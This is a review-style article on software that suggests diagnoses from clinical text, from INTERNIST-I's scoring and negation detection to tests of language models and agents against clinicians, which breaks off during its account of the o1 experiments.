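# Computer-suggested diagnoses from clinical text: what has and has not been shown to help clinicians

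## How a program gets from a clinical note to a suggested diagnosis

Diagnostic decision support is software that suggests, ranks or questions diagnoses for a clinician, who makes the decision. Researchers have built such programs since the 1950s. Early ones matched symptoms against tables of diseases, later ones picked findings out of written records, and the newest use language models. Language models are trained on very large amounts of text and produce text in response to text. The input is clinical text, which is anything written about a patient, such as triage notes, doctors' and nurses' notes, referral letters, and reports of scans and tests.

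A diagnosis is the condition a clinician believes explains a patient's findings. Several conditions usually seem possible at first, and the list of them in rough order of likelihood is called the differential diagnosis. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) describe a patient in a Swiss hospital whose doctors had paused a blood-thinning drug before a bowel procedure. Three days later the patient felt a sharp chest pain on breathing in, then became breathless and feverish, with falling blood pressure. The differential diagnosis for these findings includes both pneumonia and a blood clot in the lungs. The team suspected pneumonia, saw no sign of it on the chest X-ray, and chose to watch and wait. The patient collapsed later that day, and a CT scan showed clots in both lungs.

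### How often diagnosis fails

*Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors* quotes the US National Academy of Medicine's definition of diagnostic error as any failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of a patient's problem, or to tell the patient. Marx and colleagues used a similar definition, a missed opportunity to make a correct and timely diagnosis. They reviewed the records of adults admitted to internal medicine at five Swiss hospitals in 2022, in random order, until they had found at least 50 patients with an error. Of the 347 patients reviewed, 52 (15%, 95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%) had at least one diagnostic error, and 43 of those 52 came to some harm.

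The figure depends on reviewers' judgement. Two internists separately read each record and completed a 13-item questionnaire. In the last item they rated, from 1 to 7, whether the clinicians had missed an opportunity, and a score of 5 or more counted as an error. The internists initially disagreed on 48 patients, and 32 of these were classed as errors after discussion with senior colleagues, making up most of the 52 errors found. Partly for this reason, some researchers count something easier to establish. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (2026), for example, measures how often the emergency department's diagnosis differs from the one at discharge.

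Error rates also depend on which patients are studied. Axios' *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (2024) reports an error rate of about 23% in a study of nearly 2,500 patients at 29 US academic hospitals, but all of them had died or gone to intensive care. The widely repeated estimate that US emergency departments may misdiagnose more than 7.4 million patients comes from four small studies, all from outside the United States, according to *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*.

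In 40 of the 52 Swiss cases, the clinicians considered the correct diagnosis late or never, and software that suggests diagnoses might help with that. But in 31 cases they also ordered a necessary test late or not at all, and in 30 they failed to act properly on a critical finding from the physical examination. A list of suggested diagnoses does not by itself correct either of these errors.

### A person codes the findings and the program scores the diseases

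Jack Myers, a physician, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, built INTERNIST-I at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s to cover all of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes the program in enough detail for a reader to redo its calculations by hand. After 15 person-years of work, the program contained profiles of over 500 diseases, written in a fixed vocabulary of about 3,550 findings.

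Each finding on a disease's profile has two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding suggests the disease; a 5 means the finding occurs only in that disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. A third number, the import, depends only on the finding and rates how important it is to explain that finding in any patient. Myers and his students chose all three numbers after reading the literature and consulting experts, because nobody had published measured rates for most diseases.

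The user types in what the patient has and what the patient lacks. The program then collects every disease whose profile contains any of the findings present, and scores each one by adding points from this scale:

| Value | Present, and on the profile (by evoking strength) | On the profile, but absent (by frequency) | Present, but not on the profile (by import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
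| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has jaundice and spider angiomata (small spider-shaped clusters of blood vessels in the skin) but no pain in the upper right abdomen. The weights below for alcoholic hepatitis come from its published profile. The weights for a bile-duct stone and the import of the angiomata are invented for this example.

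| Finding | Alcoholic hepatitis | Bile-duct stone |
|---|---|---|
| Jaundice, present | strength 1: +4 | strength 2: +10 |
| Spider angiomata, present | strength 2: +10 | not on profile, import 3: −10 |
| Upper right abdominal pain, absent | frequency 3: −7 | frequency 4: −15 |
| Total | +7 | −15 |

Hepatitis leads by 22 points. The scores are not probabilities, and only the gap between rivals matters. Two diseases are rivals if the findings that one leaves unexplained are a subset of those that the other leaves unexplained. Hepatitis and the stone are rivals because hepatitis explains both findings and the stone explains only one. INTERNIST-I settles on a diagnosis when it leads its nearest rival by at least 90 points. When the gap is as small as 22, the program asks questions whose answers could spread the scores, covering history and examination before expensive or invasive tests. Even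 if a liver biopsy showed one of the two findings that most strongly suggest hepatitis in its profile, that result would add only 20 points to hepatitis and subtract at most 40 from the stone, for a lead of at most 82. If the program runs out of useful questions, it displays the unresolved list.

After the program selects a disease, it sets aside every finding that the disease explains and repeats the process on the rest, giving bonus points to diseases linked to the one it just selected. This lets it diagnose several conditions in one patient, but it can also cause errors. In one case, it attributed low blood potassium to hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. Low potassium helps bring on encephalopathy, so the low potassium needed its own explanation. The program also counts bilirubin in the blood and bilirubin in the urine as separate evidence, even though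 they usually occur together, so it favours common explanations.

With INTERNIST-I, the clinician has to read the note and enter the findings. In one published consultation, the user entered 50 findings as present and 15 as absent, using the program's vocabulary. These went into a single list because INTERNIST-I cannot represent time. In its first formal test, the program missed 18 of 43 diagnoses, while the hospital's clinicians missed 15. After that test, Miller and colleagues did not consider it reliable enough for clinical use.

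### Software picks the findings out of the note

Software could extract the findings from the note so that clinicians don't have to type them in. A word search is not enough, because it would also pick up conditions that the doctor mentioned only to record that the patient did not have them. For *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007), a physician marked every mention of 55 conditions relevant to chest illness in 90 emergency department reports. Of the 1,620 mentions, 773 were negated in this way.

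The system goes from report to conclusion in four steps. It first finds each mention of the 55 conditions. It then labels whether the writer affirms or denies the condition, whether it is recent, historical or hypothetical ("should return if she develops fever"), and whether it belongs to the patient or to someone else, such as a father with heart failure. Next, it merges the mentions so that each condition is marked as acute, chronic or absent. Finally, a trained classifier, a statistical model fitted to examples with known answers, uses the 55 results to predict whether the patient has an acute illness of the lower airways. The labelling step found 97% of the negated mentions but only about two thirds of the historical ones, since "history of" can refer to decades of lung disease or to three days of a blocked nose.

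ConText inherited its treatment of phrases such as "no evidence of pneumonia" from a program named NegEx, which searches for a negating phrase and marks a condition as absent if no more than five words separate the two. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, tested NegEx on 1,000 sentences from intensive care patients' summaries. Three phrases ("no", "without" and "no evidence of") accounted for 82% of the negations it caught correctly, but NegEx missed more than a fifth of the findings that physicians had marked as absent.

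Programs have difficulty telling how much of a sentence a negation applies to. In the invented sentence "No evidence of effusion, collapse or other focal change to suggest pneumonia", eight words separate "No evidence of" from "pneumonia". That is beyond the range NegEx searches, so it records a pneumonia that the radiologist had ruled out. ConText avoids this error by searching to the end of the sentence, stopping early only at words such as "but". However, it can make the opposite error. In "no evidence of pneumothorax and the pneumonia has spread", it marks the pneumonia as absent. Even when a program handles the negation correctly, its output can mislead if the sentence describes last week's X-ray.

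Real notes are messier than invented ones. Chapman, Peterson and colleagues (2022), in *Development and evaluation of an interoperable natural language processing system*, wrote 782 rules for pneumonia alone, using records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Of these, 288 only recognise section headings, which matter because "pneumonia" under "Admission Diagnosis" may be a suspicion that the doctors later dropped. "Rule out pneumonia" means that the doctor suspects it when the phrase appears in an emergency doctor's plan, but in an X-ray report it gives only the reason for the scan. The rules failed on phrases such as "was negative pna" and "Signs of pneumonia on imaging - 0", and on a mention of pneumonia injections, which are vaccines. Some reports are also uncertain, so Liu, Clark and colleagues (2013), in *Automated identification of pneumonia in chest radiograph reports in critically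 ill patients*, gave their program a third category, "possible", for these cases.

Rules written in one hospital system can also be less accurate in another, depending on the type of note. When the pneumonia program flagged a discharge summary, it was right 88.3% of the time at Veterans Affairs but 65.5% of the time at the University of Utah, largely because doctors there wrote longer accounts of what they had suspected along the way. Adding 34 rules raised the Utah figure only to 75.0%. On emergency notes, the share of correct flags hardly fell at Utah. The same team tried a trained classifier in place of the rules, and fewer than half of its flags on emergency notes were right. This was a weak test of machine learning because the classifier had a few hundred notes to learn from and could process only a limited length of each.

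### A language model takes the whole note

A language model such as GPT-4o takes the note and a request, for example for a ranked differential, and generates an answer piece by piece. Each piece depends on the note, the text already generated, and patterns learned in training. Negation, timing and family history all affect the answer without a vocabulary of findings, a list of negating phrases or any other explicit rules. When the answer is wrong, there is no profile to open or score to recompute. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* warns that a differential can be fluent and convincing even when the details of the case do not support it.

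A test on real records has to leave out text that gives the diagnosis, because a model could otherwise copy it. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) tested models on the history, consultation notes, laboratory results, vital signs and examination findings of ten neurology patients. It left out their discharge letters because these contain the diagnosis.

In everyday use the model often gets much less than that. Barish, Auerbach and Ranji (2026), in *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, advise hospital doctors to write a short summary of the salient features, remove anything that identifies the patient, and then ask for a ranked differential with the evidence for and against each entry. They argue, reasonably, that writing the summary makes the doctor think first and keeps private records out of public systems. But the model then depends on a person to translate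 the case, as INTERNIST-I did. A doctor convinced that the Swiss patient had pneumonia might well summarise the fever, the breathlessness and the clear X-ray, and leave out the paused blood thinner, which the model then could not take into account.

Barish and colleagues recommend "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate steps before the answer, for differentials. For questions of fact they prefer retrieval, in which the program searches a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds along with the question. *Digital Health Revolution in Saudi Arabia* argues for retrieval because a model on its own may have outdated knowledge, may produce unsupported statements, and gives a clinician little to check. In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026) cut 1,343 articles on individual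 drugs into 8,759 segments and converted each into a string of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When someone asks about a drug and a damaged liver, the program finds the segments closest in meaning, with extra weight for the drug in question, and the model uses them to answer. Retrieval can correct the model's errors about medicine, but not errors about the patient in the note. Barish and colleagues also think that retrieval tools such as OpenEvidence may be less useful for generating a differential than for looking things up.

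### On request, in the background, or as an interruption

Some tools suggest diagnoses only when asked, as INTERNIST-I did and chatbots do. This avoids distracting clinicians who don't want help, but it relies on them having doubts, and the doctors who most need a second opinion may be those who feel sure. The Swiss team, for example, found its explanation plausible enough to wait.

Other tools check notes in the background, without being asked. The Veterans Affairs pneumonia program is a step towards such a tool. Chapman and colleagues want to compare the emergency diagnosis with the X-ray report and the discharge summary, and to send doctors feedback where they differ. That feedback would arrive after the patient has gone home, so it could help only later patients. A background check that runs during the visit can also help the current patient, if someone sees the result in time.

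An alert interrupts the clinician's work, sometimes until the clinician responds. AI Consult, a language-model tool in Kenyan clinics, checks notes in the background and interrupts only for problems it grades as serious. Barish and colleagues cite an older rule for all decision support, the "five rights": the right information, to the right person, in the right format, through the right channel, at the right time. Alerts do well on timing, but they take attention from clinicians who did not ask for them, so their usefulness depends heavily on how often they are correct.

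### Why an accurate alert can be mostly wrong

Three measures describe how a yes-or-no tool performs. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Papers on text-reading software often use "recall" for sensitivity and "precision" for positive predictive value.

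Sensitivity and specificity can both be high while the positive predictive value is dismal. Imagine a tool that checks the notes of 10,000 patients for a dangerous condition that 20 of them have, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. It flags 19 of the 20. It also flags 5% of the other 9,980, which is 499 people. That makes 518 alerts, of which 19 are right: a positive predictive value of 3.7%, or one good alert in 27. Yet the tool gave the correct verdict on 95% of patients. (A tool that never raised an alert would be correct on 99.8% of them, which is why overall accuracy says so little about rare conditions.)

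Most of the alerts are false because the condition is rare, not because the tool is faulty. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by about 500 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than correct ones. If 2,000 of the 10,000 patients had the condition, the same tool would raise 1,900 correct alerts and 400 false ones, and 83% would be correct. For even half the alerts to be correct with the rare condition, specificity would have to rise to 99.8%.

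A positive predictive value depends on the group of patients in which it is measured. The pneumonia program's 88.3% came from discharge summaries that the team had preselected by keyword, and in nearly half of the summaries the team annotated, the doctor had diagnosed or suspected pneumonia. The figure would be lower among all patients on a ward. A value of 3.7% means that doctors check about 27 charts to find one patient with the condition. That may be worthwhile if the condition is lethal and the check is quick, provided that the doctors have not already found that patient and still read the alerts after many false alarms.

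### What has to happen before a patient benefits

Lederman, Lederman and Verspoor (2022), in *Tasks as needs*, observe that programs for clinical text have had little practical use and that hospitals rarely deploy them. Such a program needs more than accuracy to help a patient. Suppose that software had put a clot in the lungs at the top of the list for the Swiss patient on the morning of the collapse. The suggestion would have been right, and it would have added something, because the team was thinking of pneumonia. But somebody would still have had to see it before the afternoon and believe it over a working diagnosis that fitted the fever. It would then have had to change care, here by leading to an earlier CT scan and treatment. The change in care would also have had to matter. If the clots were already too large for a few hours to make a difference, the patient would have collapsed anyway.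 If each of these six conditions held four times in five, independently of the others, about one suggestion in four would help the patient.

Different kinds of study test different links between a program's suggestion and a change in care. Running a program alone on written cases tests only whether it is right. Comparing it with clinicians on the same cases gives some indication of whether it could add something, though a program can beat doctors on average and still miss the cases that they miss. Experiments that put the program's advice in front of clinicians test whether it adds something and whether they believe it. These experiments don't test whether clinicians would see the advice in practice, because the experimenter makes sure they do, and any change in care is hypothetical. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice test whether clinicians reject advice they shouldn't believe.

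Studies of tools in working hospitals can show whether busy clinicians look at the advice and act on it. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* reports on trainee doctors who consulted ISABEL, a program that suggests diagnoses for sick children. They spent a median of 1 minute 38 seconds on its advice. Scores for their diagnostic workup rose by 6.9 points on average, but scores for their plans of action rose by only 1.5, so much of what ISABEL added to their thinking did not carry through to their decisions about what to do.

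Only a trial that follows patients can show whether a program's suggestions affect what happens to them. *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality* is the protocol for a trial in which four emergency departments alternate between periods with and without a program that generates differential diagnoses. During the periods with the program, doctors are to consult it at least once in each workup, so they should see its suggestions. The researchers then count patients who need unplanned care after discharge, whose diagnosis changes, who die, or who unexpectedly need more intensive care within a day of admission. Because such a trial tests every step together, a finding of no difference would not by itself show which step failed.

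## Tests of the program alone on written cases and records

The simplest way to test a diagnostic program is to give it a written case and have scorers check whether its list of diagnoses includes the reference diagnosis, the one the study treats as correct. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, credit the idea to Ledley and Lusted (1959), who argued in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* for judging medical computing on complex cases.

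### INTERNIST-I and the journal conferences

Researchers have often taken their cases from the clinicopathological conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes. At each conference, an expert works towards a diagnosis from a patient's history and early test results, and then a pathologist reveals the answer.

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-I on conferences from 1969, a year they had not used in developing the program, and entered only the findings that the expert had. They reviewed 42 cases and kept 19, excluding the 23 in which the patient had at least one major disease that INTERNIST-I had no profile for and so could not have diagnosed. A loss of that size is unsurprising, because the program covered at most three quarters of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a case involves three of them, the chance that the program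 covers all three is at most 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%.

The 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses between them:

| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Conference experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, but only as the top of an unresolved list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-I did slightly worse than the clinicians and much worse than the experts, although it made no more false diagnoses than they did. For a program meant to give a second opinion, whether it makes the same errors as clinicians matters more than how many it makes. In 11 of its 18 misses, the clinicians, the expert or both had also missed the diagnosis. In seven instances, it found a diagnosis that the clinicians or the expert had missed.

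Miller and colleagues warned against using conference cases to validate a program for clinical use, but researchers have kept using them as the main benchmark. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) uses all 377 diagnostic conferences from January 2015 to February 2025. Researchers have also tested OpenAI's o1-preview and Microsoft's MAI-DxO on cases from this series.

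### Four commercial programs in the 1990s

Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, tested the programs that a hospital could then buy: Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, which descended from INTERNIST-I. Ten expert clinicians wrote vignettes of 105 real patients who were hard to diagnose, choosing what to include in each. The team entered each vignette in each program's own vocabulary, and both the programs and the experts produced ranked lists of possible diagnoses.

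The programs suggested the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. But on average only 19% to 37% of a program's suggestions were relevant, so a doctor would have had to read roughly three to five to find one worth considering. The programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses the experts had listed as reasonable. No program was best on every measure.

More encouragingly, each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but judged relevant once they saw them. A doctor would want such suggestions from a second opinion, but they help only if the doctor can pick them out of the list. Berner and colleagues therefore recommended the programs only for physicians who could use the relevant suggestions and ignore the others.

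A correct diagnosis far down a long list is not much help. If only QMR's first five suggestions count, its score on the 1994 cases drops to 35%. It did about as well on ordinary hospital charts in Calgary, where researchers tested a 1994 version in 1995–96. They screened 1,144 consecutive patients on a teaching ward and kept the 154 who had arrived with an undiagnosed illness and whose final diagnosis was objectively proven. From each chart they extracted what was known at referral, leaving out the admitting doctors' own impressions. Two physicians who knew QMR but were not experts in it then each entered the information from all 154 charts.

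One physician using QMR got the correct diagnosis among the first five suggestions in 62 cases (40%) and the other in 56 (36%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correct diagnosis came first in 23% of cases and appeared somewhere on the list in 65%. For a woman with an abscess of the ovary and fallopian tube, QMR listed more than 200 conditions, and the correct one was number 156.

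In another test, on 27 of the journal's conferences, QMR put the correct diagnosis among its first five 93% of the time. The testers had entered all the final information about each case, whereas the Calgary charts stopped at referral, when a doctor would want help. The two sets of patients differed in other ways too, but a gap of more than 50 points suggests that a program's score depends heavily on how much diagnostic work somebody has already done.

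### When the program has to ask for information

Language models removed the need to code findings by hand, which made it practical to test programs on thousands of real records. The usual source is MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from a hospital in Boston. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used MIMIC-IV records of 2,400 patients who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had one of four conditions: appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall).

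The researchers ran the test in two ways. In one, the model received the history, examination, laboratory results and scan reports all at once. In the other, it received only the history and had to request everything else, and the researchers' software returned whatever was in the patient's record. Data-use rules kept them from sending the records to outside companies, so they tested Meta's Llama 2 and models derived from it instead of GPT-4.

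All three models that could complete both versions did worse when they had to ask for information than when it was supplied. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 45.5%. The models often settled on a diagnosis before requesting the tests that guidelines call for, and they misread results when they got them. Given a laboratory value alongside its normal range, Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of the low values as low. Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered one model's accuracy on gallbladder cases by 10.6 points. Even with all the information supplied, the models were 16 to 25 points less accurate than four hospital doctors on a subset of 80 patients.

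Those scores are now out of date. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, including Hager, reproduced the full-information test with newer models and found accuracies of 82.0% to 90.4%. The lowest came from Qwen3.5 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 70 billion in Llama 2 Chat. They also built a larger test with 10,000 patients and 19 diseases, including heart attacks and clots in the lungs. In this test, the model starts with only the patient's demographic details and main complaint, and can then request single items, such as an abdominal examination or one blood test, for up to ten rounds. Accuracy ranged from 51.3% for Qwen3.5 2B to 87.9% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

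The two tests use different patients and different diseases, so their results don't show that a good model now does just as well when it has to ask for information. In the asking test, the model also receives the names of the 19 candidate diagnoses, a considerable help that a doctor in an emergency department doesn't get.

Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026, *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*) made the fairer comparison by testing 15 models on the same 468 cases, both with full information and when the model had to ask for it. Accuracy was 12.75 points lower on average when the model had to ask. Many answers went from fully correct to plainly wrong rather than partly correct, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to models settling on an answer too early. One team member works for Tencent, which made none of the models tested. Nearly half of the cases came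 from medical examinations, and the best model with full information was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is older than the Gemini models that Schwethelm and colleagues used.

| Model | Study | All information given | Model must ask | Same cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Hager and colleagues | 58.8% | 45.5% | Yes |
| OASST | Hager and colleagues | 67.8% | 54.9% | Yes |
| WizardLM | Hager and colleagues | 65.1% | 53.9% | Yes |
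| DeepSeek-V3 | Zhan and colleagues | 59.2% | 46.2% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Zhan and colleagues | 65.2% | 49.4% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 2B | Schwethelm and colleagues | 82.0% | 51.3% | No |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Schwethelm and colleagues | 90.4% | 83.6% | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Schwethelm and colleagues | 88.7% | 87.9% | No |

Scores depend on the model and have risen fast. In every matched comparison, models scored lower when they had to ask for information, but it is not yet known whether this still holds for the strongest current models.

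Other 2026 tests on MIMIC-IV also report accuracies of about 84% to 90%. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA, an agent (a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions) working in a simulated hospital record system. MIRA questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and made a diagnosis. It was right in 88.9% of 574 cases covering eight diseases. On a subset of 311 cases, it was right in 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for board-certified physicians working under the same conditions. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* reports 90.04% accuracy on a seven-disease task and 83.8% on a four-disease task for an agent that runs entirely on a hospital's own computers.

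All of these scores measure only the final answer. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 300 cases step by step, releasing each result only once the clinicians could have known it, and rated every decision. They tested seven systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese hospital. Of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, such as leaving out an urgent treatment or planning to send a high-risk patient home. For four self-hosted systems, the figure was 76.2% on MIMIC-IV cases and 39.6% on a set of published vignettes.

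These are ratings of potential harm, since no patient received the advice. A language model rated every decision, and clinicians rated a sample to correct the model's rates, but the two disagreed most about potential harm. Even if the true rate were half as high, a correct final diagnosis would be poor evidence that the first day's advice was safe, and clinicians would be most likely to use the advice on that day. One of the researchers works for the company Effyic Technology.

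### Cases chosen because they have an answer

Test cases need a definite diagnosis, which many patients never get. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the journal's conferences as diagnostic puzzles that end in a diagnosis confirmed by pathology. Its evaluation excluded 23 of 326 cases because they were mainly about treatment. The Calgary researchers kept fewer than one patient in seven. For the 19-disease test, a clinician picked diseases that the model's tools could diagnose, and software then selected admissions with enough evidence on file.

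As a result, these tests leave out patients whose illness was never explained and patients who turned out to have nothing serious. A program could score 90% on the tests and still suggest a dangerous disease to half of the healthy people who seek care.

Counting only the cases on which a tool is most confident can raise its accuracy score. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) discusses an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the encounters that passed a confidence threshold and 87.0% of those that did not. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for a company, Atman Labs, and the paper is about software that sorts patients without a clinician, but filtering can raise any tool's score in the same way. The on-premise agent reached 98.9% accuracy when its developers counted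 only the 49.4% of cases on which its repeated answers agreed most closely. Using a tool only on such cases could be sensible if doctors handle the rest, but its accuracy can't be interpreted without knowing what share of cases was counted.

Case selection does not always raise a program's score, though. Conference cases are harder than most ward cases, so they may well understate how a program would do on routine patients. Leaving out the patients whose disease QMR did not cover raised its score in Calgary only from 40% to 45% for one physician and from 36% to 41% for the other. Common diseases are not always easy to diagnose, either. MIRA missed 2 of 148 cases of appendicitis but more than a quarter of its pneumonia cases. Ferber and colleagues point out that a single recorded diagnosis can misrepresent performance when part of the clinical picture at arrival was not documented, so some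 of those misses may be faults in the reference diagnosis. A conference score is therefore a poor guide to performance on a ward and could be either too high or too low.

### Text written by someone who knew the answer

Most test cases come from discharge summaries or published reports. The writer already knows the diagnosis and naturally includes the findings that led to it. Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge that discharge summaries may leave out distracting observations, competing hypotheses and the clinicians' uncertainty at the time.

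Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much hindsight in a patient's description could affect accuracy. They gave four open models three descriptions of each of 1,053 emergency patients and had them choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. The models were right 25.4% of the time from a reconstruction of what was on file at arrival (the triage record, allergies, and past and family history), 39.7% from a summary of the kind that recent benchmarks use, and 45.3% from the history in the discharge summary. When the team repeated the comparison on 1,091 other patients, under a rule fixed beforehand, accuracy was 11 points higher with the benchmark-style summary than with the arrival record, and 18 points higher with the discharge history.

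Benchmark builders usually guard against giveaways by removing the name of the disease. Zhu and colleagues deleted diagnostic terms from all the texts, and the gaps stayed the same. The remaining clues included words such as "melena", the black stools that come from bleeding in the gut. As a safeguard for MIRA, Ferber and colleagues audited 933 conversations and found none in which the simulated patient gave the diagnosis away too early. The audit offers limited reassurance because the simulated patient answered from a history that clinicians had written, and a history can point strongly to a disease without naming it.

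Hindsight explains only part of the gap between the curated texts and the reconstructed records. A competent doctor would have asked about black stools on the first day, but the reconstruction lacks the patient interview because MIMIC-IV does not include the notes that emergency doctors write at arrival. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The four models were also fairly small, and stronger ones might do better with a sparse triage record. When six agents could order tests, the advantage of the curated texts shrank to 7.2 and 12.5 points, and the agents ranked in nearly the same order with either text. Curated cases may therefore be adequate for choosing between two models, even though they overstate how often either would be right in practice.

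### Cases the model may have seen before

A language model's training text may include the published conferences and their solutions. Miller and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by choosing conferences from a year they had not used in development. Outsiders usually cannot check what a commercial language model was trained on.

They can compare cases published before and after the training data ended. Brodeur and colleagues did this for o1-preview, whose training data ran to October 2023. It included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier conferences and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.59). That is weaker reassurance than it sounds. The percentages imply only about 34 later cases, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 10 points in favour of the later cases to 23 points in favour of the earlier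 ones. A substantial benefit from memory would fit these data, and so would none at all. (One of the co-authors works at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.)

Unpublished cases give better evidence. The vignettes from the 1994 study have been kept from public release so that later tests could use them, and Goh and colleagues drew on them for an experiment with doctors. On six of them, o1-preview had a median score of 97%, which memorized answers can hardly explain. Six cases are very few, but the MIMIC-IV results support the same conclusion, because researchers need approval to download those records and the text is less likely to have been in a training set. Memorization may still raise scores on the journal's conferences. The wording of the cases is the better-documented problem so far, with gaps of 11 to 20 points in two separate groups of patients.

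### How much research goes further than this

Most studies of language models in medicine do not use real patients' data. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to find and sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. At least a quarter of the studies had sample sizes below 30. Models outperformed humans in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had.

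The other 1,048 studies, or 23%, used data from real patients. In an earlier review of 519 studies up to early 2024, which Sivanathan and colleagues cite, the share was 5%. Practice may be improving, although the two reviews may have counted differently. Only 19 of the 1,048 studies were prospective randomised trials, and these covered all clinical uses of language models, not just diagnosis.

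## Comparisons of programs with clinicians

Several press reports in 2026 presented programs as better at diagnosis than doctors. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) appeared in May. In October, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) described a Microsoft system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Each article is based on a study in *Science*. These two studies are the strongest evidence that programs diagnose better than doctors, but most of the difficulties of scoring a program against a doctor arise in one or the other.

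### Six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that tested o1-preview on written cases and a sixth that tested its successor, o1, on emergency patients. Both models date from late 2024, and stronger ones have replaced them. The 2024 preprint's title included the words "superhuman performance", which the journal version dropped.

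The first experiment used 143 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s conferences. Two physicians scored each list of diagnoses on the Bond scale, which runs from 0 (nothing on the list is close) to 5 (the list contains the exact diagnosis). The correct diagnosis was on o1-preview's list in 78.3% of cases. On 70 conferences that GPT-4 had also attempted, o1-preview gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. The physicians also rated o1-preview's choice of next tests as correct in 87.5% of cases and unhelpful in 1.5%.

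In the second experiment, the model worked through 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, and two physicians scored how well it wrote up its reasoning. It got full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups. In an earlier study, attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) got full marks on 28 of 80, and residents, who are still in training, on 16 of 72. But Brodeur and colleagues also counted how many dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses the model listed from the first description of the patient, and on this measure it was not significantly better than either group of doctors.

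The gap was widest in the third experiment, which used five cases about what to do next for a patient. The median score was 89% for o1-preview, 42% for GPT-4, 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with their usual resources. In the fourth experiment, which used six of the unpublished vignettes from 1994, o1-preview scored about 20 points above physicians with their usual resources, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.4 points below them to 40.9 points above.

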